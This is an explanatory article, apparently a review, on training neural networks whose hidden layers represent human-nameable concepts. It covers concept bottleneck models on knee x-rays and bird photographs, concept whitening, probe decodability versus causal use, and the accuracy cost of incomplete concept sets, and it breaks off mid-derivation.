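# Training neural networks to form human-understandable concepts without losing accuracy

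## What it means for a hidden layer to match human concepts

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a knee x-ray, into an output, such as a severity grade, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training automatically adjusts thousands or billions of numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are correct on a set of examples. The intermediate results usually mean nothing to a radiologist. Research on human-understandable concepts tries to train networks so that some intermediate results stand for concepts, while the final outputs stay as accurate as before. Concepts here are properties that people recognise and can name, such as "bone spur" or "formal tone".

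### Networks, losses and training

A neural network does its arithmetic in layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a hidden layer's representation of an input is the full list of activations it computes for that input. For example, a hidden layer of 256 units might turn each x-ray into 256 numbers.

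Training needs a loss function, a formula that combines the network's errors on the training examples into a single number. For knee grading, it can be the squared difference between the predicted grade and the radiologist's grade, averaged over all x-rays. The weights start out random, and gradient descent improves them in small steps. At each step, it uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would raise the loss, then moves the weight slightly the other way. The hidden activations affect this loss only through the predicted grade.

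Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Suppose half of all x-rays show a bone spur. If a hidden unit is active on exactly those x-rays, the unit and the bone spur share one bit of mutual information. If the unit is instead active on a random half of all x-rays, their mutual information is zero.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses two tasks, knee x-ray grading and bird identification. The knee dataset has 36,369 data points from a study of patients at risk of osteoarthritis. The target is a four-level severity grade, and radiologists also scored ten clinical concepts for each image, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird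 attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. Birds of the same species therefore have identical concept labels, while knees with the same grade can have different ones.

### Why accuracy leaves the hidden layer open

Suppose a trained network grades knee x-rays well. The layers up to some hidden layer compute a representation $f(x)$ from the x-ray $x$, and the remaining layers, $g$, compute the grade from that representation. We can multiply the representation by a rotation matrix $Q$ and have the later layers undo the rotation. Since $g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$, the new network gives every x-ray the same grade as the old one. But each of its hidden units is now a mixture of the old ones, so if unit 17 tracked bone spurs before, there may no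 longer be a single unit that does. There are infinitely many such rotations, and the task loss is the same for all of them.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether individual units matched human concepts in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained here to classify scenes. It compared the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with images labelled for over a thousand visual concepts, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the image regions that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the regions labelled with that concept. Randomly rotating the layer's activations, which by construction left accuracy unchanged, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

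The original layer had far more detectors than its rotated copy, so ordinary training had aligned some units with human categories without being designed to. In the same layer, human raters accepted a written description of the most strongly activating image patches for 194 of the 256 units. But the threshold for a detector was low (an overlap above just 4% of the combined area), and a description of a unit's strongest activations does not explain its weaker ones. The task loss also does nothing to preserve any alignment that emerges. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from accuracy, and the rotation argument strongly supports that conclusion.

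A rotation is an artificial intervention, but real training procedures can also produce networks with the same output and very different hidden units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same image of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network does, and each hidden unit can be drawn as a picture too. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The other was trained by gradient descent. The hidden units look orderly in the bred network and disorganised in the other. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) recreated the comparison with an image of a butterfly. The bred network's units respect the mirror symmetry of the wings,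 while those of the network trained by gradient descent mostly do not.

Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper on a toy domain, and they do not claim that gradient descent always ends this way. A related paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), goes further and claims that orderly representations are rare among the representations that solve a given problem. This is plausible, but a handful of pictures cannot establish it for large models.

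According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks grow more alike internally as they scale, even across images and text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-tests this claim. Researchers still disagree about what converges, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes which inputs a network treats as related from the distances in its representation space. The dispute matters less for human concepts than it might seem, because rotating a representation space changes neither the distances between inputs nor their nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly on both and still differ completely in what their individual units track.

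### Decodable, dedicated, used

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "aligned", which covers at least three claims about a hidden layer and a concept such as "bone spur":

- The concept is **decodable**: from the layer's activations, a simple calculation can recover whether the x-ray shows a bone spur.
- The concept has a **dedicated** unit, which stands for bone spurs and for nothing else.
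- The concept is **used**: the predicted grade depends on it, so that changing the bone-spur information in the layer changes the grade.

Rotating a layer's activations removes the units dedicated to individual concepts, but a weighted sum of the activations can still recover exactly what it could before, and the output depends on the same information.

The usual test for decodability is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a concept from a network's frozen activations. Probes can predict many concepts this way. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity, through the training of two language models. The models were trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), yet the probes usually improved steadily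 during training.

A probe can score well by memorising a label for each word, so Wang and colleagues trained a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its score. Even the corrected score was a poor indicator of what training was acting on. For several properties, it rose and then levelled off, while the sensitivity of the loss to the corresponding directions in the layer peaked and then fell.

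A probe can even succeed on a concept that the network had no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense (69,652 for training), so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

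Most of that tense information came from the word vectors, lists of numbers for each word that other researchers had computed earlier from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the two scores dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%, much lower but still above chance. Their automatic sorting by tense matched the benchmark's labels only about 89% of the time, so it may have let some present-tense sentences through. A second experiment avoided this problem. They generated strings of letters, made the task depend only on the first letter, and inserted "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the hidden layer was small. A network with spare capacity seems to keep information that it does not need.

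Ravichander and colleagues inferred from the design of the task that the information was not used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested for use by intervening on the network. They trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models), with only two layers, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet erasing the directions that the probes had found did not lower accuracy at all. Blocking a single attention link, which carries information from the matching opening bracket to the closing one, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Further interventions showed that the erased directions do play some part in determining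 where the attention link points, so calling them "unused" would be slightly too strong.

A network can also use a concept that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in an image. In its middle layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count poorly, but transplanting those patches' activations from one image into another could flip the predicted count. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but the transplants had no effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar gap for a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. They found that the features that align best with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. A probe score, high or low, therefore shows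 only whether a concept is decodable. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Building concepts in

If the task loss leaves the hidden layer open, the obvious remedy is to add something to the loss. Most of the methods in this field share one general form:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{interp}}$$

The interpretability loss $L_{\text{interp}}$ penalises a hidden layer that lacks the desired organisation. For the knee task, it can be the squared difference between a chosen unit's activation and the radiologist's bone-spur score. The factor λ sets the weight of this loss relative to the task loss. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. As λ grows, a given improvement in the layer's organisation can outweigh a larger increase in task error.

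The extra term need not involve human labels. Sheppard and colleagues use a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and the rebuilding error serves as the penalty. They raise λ gradually from zero so that the main network can start fitting its data first. On a small arithmetic task, the network generalised in about 12 times fewer training steps with the penalty than without it. But this penalty favours regular patterns, which a person may not be able to name.

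The names come from concept labels, which the training data has to include. Osteoarthritis is convenient because radiologists already score the ten concepts when they grade a knee. In most fields, someone has to label the concepts specifically for training.

Labels and a loss are still not enough to make a network use a concept. If a network has separate outputs for the bone spur and the severity grade, with a loss on each, training will make the bone spur decodable. But, as Koh and colleagues point out, overwriting the bone-spur output doesn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from that output. Making the grade depend on the predicted bone spur requires a different architecture, such as a concept bottleneck, which computes the grade from the predicted concepts alone.

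Post-hoc interpretability trains a network for accuracy first and explains it afterwards. It can therefore be used on existing networks, without any control over how they were built, but the network may not have learned the concept being looked for. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard knee-grading network, the probes' typical error on the radiologists' concept scores was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for networks trained on those concepts. On birds, the probes got 9% of attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the concept-trained networks. Even an accurate probe gives no clear way to change one concept in the network without changing others. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that all such failures occur because standard training never creates the structure that post-hoc methods try to recover. Guide Labs builds interpretable models, so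 it has a stake in this argument, and "never" is too strong. The detectors that Bau and colleagues found suggest that standard training can create such structure, though not reliably.

Predicting concepts first is an old idea. In 2009, Neeraj Kumar and colleagues used it to recognise faces, and Christoph Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals. Their systems predicted describable attributes, then used those to work out the answer. Neither system was an end-to-end neural network, in which every layer is trained to get from pixels to the answer, and such networks soon became more accurate. According to Koh and colleagues, this gave many people the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy. But the 2009 systems also had less powerful models underneath, so the comparison could not show whether the concepts were responsible for the lower accuracy. Attribute-based models remained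 in use mainly where training examples were scarce and shared attributes could help with unfamiliar categories. Around 2018, researchers began using concept layers again, this time inside deep networks, for specific tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease.

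## Training a layer to predict labelled concepts

Koh and colleagues named the concept bottleneck model in 2020 and described how to build one from an ordinary network. They resize one hidden layer to have one unit per concept, which means ten units for the knee x-rays and 112 for the birds. They then add a concept loss that penalises each unit for departing from its concept's label. The remaining layers compute the target only from these units, so an x-ray can affect the predicted grade only through the values of ten named concepts. A new x-ray needs no concept labels, because the network predicts the concepts itself.

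### Three training schemes

As before, $f$ stands for the layers up to the chosen hidden layer (the encoder) and $g$ for the layers after it. For an input $x$, the predicted concepts are $f(x)$ and the predicted target is $g(f(x))$. The concept loss $L_C$ compares one predicted concept with its label, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the predicted target with the true one. Both losses are squared differences for the knees and cross-entropies for the birds. Cross-entropy grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability.

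Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits them separately:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(f_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(c_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $i$ indexes the training examples and $j$ the concepts. The second part, $g$, learns from the radiologists' concept scores. On a new x-ray, though, it receives the encoder's predicted scores, which contain errors that were not in its training data.

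Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $g$ to the encoder's predictions:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(\hat f(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

This lets $g$ adapt to the encoder's typical mistakes. For instance, if the encoder often overestimates joint space narrowing, $g$ can learn to give that prediction less weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

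$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(g(f(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(f_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

In joint training, the task loss also changes the encoder. This can make a concept unit's output differ from its label where that improves the task prediction, and the unit may encode information beyond its concept, which is called leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds on sequential training as a compromise that avoids the mismatch of independent training and limits leakage.

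When λ is near zero, joint training becomes ordinary training. The network still has the narrow layer, but training doesn't make its units match the concepts. When λ is very large, the concept loss alone determines the encoder, and $g$ learns from whatever the encoder predicts, which amounts to sequential training.

Between these limits, λ sets how heavily joint training weights concept loss relative to task loss. Suppose encoder A has a task loss of 0.50 and a concept loss of 4.0, while encoder B has 0.60 and 2.0. At λ = 0.01, A has the lower total, with 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 against 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62 for B. At λ = 1, B has the lower total, with 2.60 against 4.50. At λ = 0.05, both totals are 0.70, because B's concept loss is lower by 2.0, which exactly offsets its 0.10 higher task loss when multiplied by λ.

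Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy. This gave λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Values of λ from different tasks are not comparable, because the formula adds up the losses of all the attributes. For the birds, 112 attribute losses, each multiplied by 0.01, add up to 1.12 times the average attribute's loss.

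### Accuracy on knees and birds

For the knees, the encoder was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and three small layers predicted the grade from the concepts. For the birds, the encoder was Inception-v3, a larger image network, followed by a single linear layer. The standard model had the same architecture, including the narrow layer, but no concept loss. A multi-task model used the concept labels without a bottleneck. It predicted the target as usual, while an extra loss trained its last hidden layer to be predictive of the concepts too.

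The knee errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value. Grades run from 0 to 3. The concept scores are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species wrong | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
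| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottleneck models had about 5% less error than the standard model, a larger difference than the variation between training runs. The narrow layer by itself made almost no difference on either task. Without it, the standard model's error was 0.443 on knees and 17.3% on birds.

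The knee data make this outcome more likely. Radiologists use these concepts when they assign the grade, so the concepts leave out little that matters. The way the concepts were labelled also gives the labels some information about the grade. Apart from joint-space narrowing, the study assessed the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing concepts to zero. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight rare concepts, such as cysts, after finding that rare concepts were hard to predict and made the predicted grades less accurate.

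On the bird task, every bottleneck model did worse than the standard model. Joint training added 2.4 percentage points of error and independent training added 6.5, so the independent model misidentified over a third more birds than the standard one. Koh and colleagues call the models comparable overall but acknowledge some trade-off on this task. In the joint bird model, $g$ receives a raw score for each attribute, which can be any number. Converting the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 before passing them to $g$ raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the conversion makes training harder. Raw scores also leave more room for information beyond whether an attribute is present, which could account for part of the difference.

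The bottlenecks also beat linear probes on two other measures. The correlation between predicted and true concept scores on the knee data was 0.84 for the bottlenecks and 0.72 for the probes. The F1 score on the bird data, which accounts for both missed attributes and false alarms, was 0.92 for the bottlenecks and 0.77 for the probes. Koh and colleagues also tried a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages interpretable features without using concept labels. Probes on this network had an error of 0.676, no better than probes on the standard knee model.

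### Fewer examples and unfamiliar backgrounds

Concept labels can reduce the number of training examples a model needs. On the knee dataset, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird dataset, the joint model was only slightly better than the standard model when data were scarce, and the independent and sequential models were worse than the standard model at every amount of data.

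Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case to see when such savings are possible. The input has $d$ normally distributed numbers, the $k$ concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise, the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise, and both models use linear regression. Excess error means the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the number of training examples grows, the two excess errors satisfy

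$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and $r = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about a half. The bottleneck therefore helps most when a few low-noise concepts summarise a large input and the target is noisy. The analysis also assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the target, which is often untrue of real concept sets.

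Concept training also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, so that all robins might appear against the sky. For the test images, they shuffled the scenes, so that robins might appear on grassy plains instead. The standard model misidentified the species of 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many species share an attribute such as black wings. The training images therefore show the attribute against many backgrounds, and the background predicts the attribute less well than the species. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to bring the same benefit.

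### What the bird labels contain

The bird results are hard to interpret because the majority vote gave every bird of a species the same attributes. Each species has its own distinct list of 112 yes-or-no answers, so the species determines every attribute, and the full list identifies the species. A network could therefore achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species from any cue and outputting its list, without detecting the individual attributes.

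Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how far these labels depart from the photographs in CUB, the bird dataset. The original dataset also has labels for each image, from a single crowdworker who marked what was visible. The species-level labels agree with the image labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on only 84% when the comparison is limited to labels the worker was sure of. Some of the mismatch comes from legs or tails that are out of view, and some from differences between males and females of one species.

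A network that reported only what the crowdworkers saw would thus disagree with about 18% of the species-level labels, but the bottleneck models disagreed with about 3%. They must have predicted attributes typical of the species, whether or not the photograph showed them.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the per-image attribute labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. The joint model's 80% is so much higher that the visible attributes, as people recorded them, are unlikely to explain most of its accuracy. A model that used only the concepts could still exceed 37.5%, because the crowdworkers made mistakes and a network can pick up degrees of evidence that yes-or-no labels leave out.

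Images that break the usual link between species and attributes raise the same suspicion. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of 33 species, each with one attribute replaced. Shown a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown and the other standard blue jay attributes. Models trained on per-image labels could not reliably detect the new attributes either, so the majority vote is not the only cause. Because blue jays in real photographs have blue crowns, even perfect labels would do little to teach a network to recognize the crown separately from the species.

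The networks did better than the standard model on the shuffled backgrounds, so lookup can't fully explain their predictions. If they had only recognised each species by its background and output its list of attributes, they should have done as badly as the standard model. Training on attributes must therefore have made them rely at least partly on features of the birds.

### Concept labels without the bottleneck

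The multi-task model had the lowest bird error, at 16.2%. The joint model learned from the same attribute labels but had an error of 19.9%. The most obvious difference between them is that only the joint model had to predict species through the attributes, which suggests that the bottleneck adds about 3.7 points of error. The joint model's error is only 2.4 points higher than the standard model's, but that comparison understates the bottleneck's effect because learning from concept labels also helps the joint model. On the knees, the multi-task model's error of 0.425 is close to the joint model's 0.418, so the bottleneck does not seem to increase error there, even by this stricter comparison.

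If only accuracy matters, multi-task training is therefore the better choice for the bird task. The bottleneck is still useful because its prediction depends on the named units, so a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change.

### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) reserve a few directions of a hidden layer for named concepts and leave the rest free. Their method uses the freedom to rotate a layer, which Bau and colleagues used to scramble the units in their experiment. If later layers can undo any rotation, one can choose a rotation that lines up the layer's axes with concepts.

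The method first whitens the layer. Whitening shifts, rescales and mixes the activations so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and no two are correlated. For a vector of activations $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how strongly each pair of units varies together), the step is

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad \text{where } W^{T}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

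Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so many rotations are equally valid. Concept whitening chooses the one that gives the examples of each concept the highest average activation on that concept's own axis:

$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j^{T}\, \bar z_j \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{T}Q = I$$

Here $\bar z_j$ is the average whitened activation for the examples of concept $j$, and the axis $q_j$ is a column of the rotation matrix $Q$. If a layer has two units and the average activation for airplane pictures is (0.6, 0.8), turning the first axis to point in that direction changes the average's coordinates to (1, 0). The axes have to stay at right angles, so with several concepts the best rotation is usually a compromise.

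The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes from Places365, a dataset with 365 categories such as "bedroom" and "airfield", and took their concepts from cropped pictures of 80 kinds of object in another dataset. After every 20 batches of scene images, training pauses to update the rotation with the object pictures while the other weights stay fixed. Batch normalisation, a standard layer, rescales activations without decorrelating them. Whitening does both, so it can replace a batch normalisation layer in an existing network. After this replacement, the networks needed only one further pass through the scene images.

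The method changed scene classification accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in four common image networks: from 53.6% to 53.3%, from 54.5% to 53.9%, from 54.7% to 54.9% and from 55.3% to 55.5%. These runs used three concepts at a time. Increasing this to nine in one of the networks lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On 9,058 images of skin lesions, the method raised accuracy at spotting malignant ones from 71.65% to 72.26%, with malignant and benign lesions given equal weight.

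The method has little effect on accuracy largely because it constrains so little of the layer. In the skin-lesion network, two of the layer's 512 axes stood for concepts, "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm", and the later layers could use the other 510 freely. Chen and colleagues measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values between images and seeing how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis had no effect. The size axis mattered more than most, but the most important axis had no assigned concept and seemed to respond to the borders of the lesions. A concept bottleneck would have had to predict malignancy from age and size alone, so the two methods' accuracy figures do not measure the same thing.

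Concept whitening separated the concepts. In an ordinary network, pictures of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding a loss for classifying the concepts left the similarity at about 0.74, while concept whitening reduced it to 0.05. However, an axis can be separate from the others without representing its intended concept. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, its "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. An airplane picture scored higher on that axis than a picture of another object 82% of the time, compared with 99% in the sixteenth layer.

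Chen and colleagues note that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because real concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" often occur together. Two uncorrelated units cannot exactly track two correlated concepts. They suggest whitening only between broad topics and allowing correlations within each topic, but they did not test this.

### Both methods in 2025 and 2026

Many later models build on the concept bottleneck. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls the 2020 paper the seminal work on supervised concept learning. The three training schemes are still in use. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the joint loss unchanged. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares all three schemes on images of industrial defects and chooses joint training, which performed much like independent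 training but detected defective images slightly better. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also trains jointly, on the 112 bird attributes, to study the leakage that joint training causes.

The source of the concept labels has changed more than the loss. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from costly hand-made labels to concepts supplied by language models. They still list the accuracy gap to opaque models among the field's open problems. They add that many recent versions use one linear layer to predict the concepts from a fixed image network's output and a second to predict the target from the concepts. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so these models can classify images without relying on what the concepts mean. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-category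 image task even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) added concept layers to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and trained them on a weighted sum of concept loss and task loss. Accuracy was on average 3.94% below CLIP's when they adapted the model to each dataset, and 9.84% below when they did not. The bird dataset remains the standard test for image models, although Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in accuracy on it.

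Concept whitening has been used less widely. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) know of only a few uses outside computer vision, including one in drug discovery. In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, they applied it to 33,520 computed crystal structures, using the angles between neighbouring atoms as concepts. The network was 84.94% accurate at identifying how a crystal's layers stack, compared with 85.58% for the same design with batch normalisation.

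Joseph and colleagues also report that whitening made the network more stable. When they gave the concept loss a very small weight, accuracy without whitening fell to about 68%. A concept loss with so little weight should barely affect ordinary training, so the drop may reflect a training run that went wrong. On a harder task, predicting magnetic order, they used nine physical concepts. The network's axes accounted for about 60% of the variation in the best-aligned concepts, which describe the atoms' outer electrons (a coefficient of determination of about 0.6).

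## Incomplete concept sets, lost accuracy and side channels

A concept bottleneck model cannot use information in its input beyond the named concepts, even when that information is useful, and information theory gives the exact size of the resulting loss.

### The ceiling

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target and $C$ the list of true concept values. Assume for now that the input determines the concepts, as when a photograph settles every question about a bird's appearance. A predictor that receives only $C$ gives each possible target a probability $q(y \mid c)$. Its log loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(y \mid c)$ for the correct target, which is the cross-entropy from the bird task in units of bits. With $p$ for the true probabilities, this loss splits into two parts:

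$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid C)\big] = H(Y \mid C) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid C)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid C)\big)\big]$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows the concepts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree, so no predictor can get below $H(Y \mid C)$. By the same reasoning, $H(Y \mid X)$ is the best log loss for a predictor that receives the whole input. Since $X$ determines $C$, adding $C$ to $X$ changes nothing, and the gap between the two is

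$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) = I(X;Y \mid C)$$

This is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the input still reveals about the target once the concepts are known. It is zero only if $p(y \mid c, x) = p(y \mid c)$ for every input, in which case the concept set is called complete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) states that real concept sets are typically incomplete.

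Suppose there are four equally likely bird species, the photograph always reveals which one it shows, and the only concept is "black wings", which is true of two species. Identifying the species takes two bits of information. The photograph provides both bits, but the concept provides only one. Even with a larger network or more training data, the bottleneck would therefore have one bit of extra loss and at most 50% accuracy, because each value of the concept leaves two equally likely species.

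Havasi and colleagues (2022) express the same idea as a fraction, the completeness score $I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X)$. It is 1 for a complete concept set and 1/2 in this example.

An incomplete concept set always increases log loss, but it does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose 70% of knees with a bone spur have severe arthritis, and the rest of the x-ray splits these knees into two equal groups, one with 60% severe cases and the other with 80%. The full x-ray gives better probabilities, but "severe" is still the best guess in both groups, so accuracy is 70% either way.

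The assumption that $X$ determines $C$ can fail, for example if the radiologist who scored the concepts had also read the patient's notes. The concept labels could then contain information about the grade that the x-ray lacks. That information does not help a model with a new patient, because the model has to compute the concepts from the x-ray. The formula therefore holds if the predicted concepts replace the true ones. Leakage can still let a trained model exceed the limit that the true concepts would impose.

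### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

This limit on accuracy applies to a particular fixed set of concepts. There is a broader dispute about whether interpretable models in general have to be less accurate, and much of it concerns tabular data rather than images.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that on such data, after careful preparation, short rule lists and other simple models often do about as well as neural networks. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict who will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

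Understanding a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, partly by exposing errors in the data. Benchmarks with fixed datasets don't measure this kind of gain.

The theoretical argument on her side uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. For a class of models $F$, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it is

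$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $f^*$ is the best model in the class. A later review by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), recounts an argument by Semenova and colleagues that a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose the set is so large that it includes a whole ball of complicated functions, meaning everything within some distance of a central one. If every complicated function has a simple function close to it, then at least one simple function lies inside the ball, and it is nearly as accurate as the best model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes from this line of work that there is "often no excuse" for using black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

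The Rashomon argument needs both a large Rashomon set and simple functions close to the complicated ones. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which none of the accurate models is interpretable, so interpretability requires giving up some accuracy. An incomplete concept set can produce this case. Over the whole population, a predictor that uses only the true concepts has a log loss at least $I(X;Y \mid C)$ above the best possible. With the single concept "black wings", no such predictor comes within one bit of the best, however many good models there are. The Rashomon argument could still support looking for a better concept set.

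Rudin's own claim about images is more modest. She accepts that deep learning has a major advantage there and says only that some forms of interpretability do not reduce accuracy. Concept whitening, which she later helped develop, is one example, but it leaves most of the layer unassigned to any concept.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out when each side is right. They do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the classifiers in a class $H$ as interpretable, which gives a smaller class $H_I$. A learning algorithm then picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, either from $H$ or from $H_I$. The error of its choice on new data has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the class, and estimation error is the further error from picking a worse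 one because the training data are limited. Restricting the class changes the total error by

$$\underbrace{\text{approx}(H_I) - \text{approx}(H)}_{\text{never negative}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{est}(H_I) - \text{est}(H)}_{\text{often negative with few data}}$$

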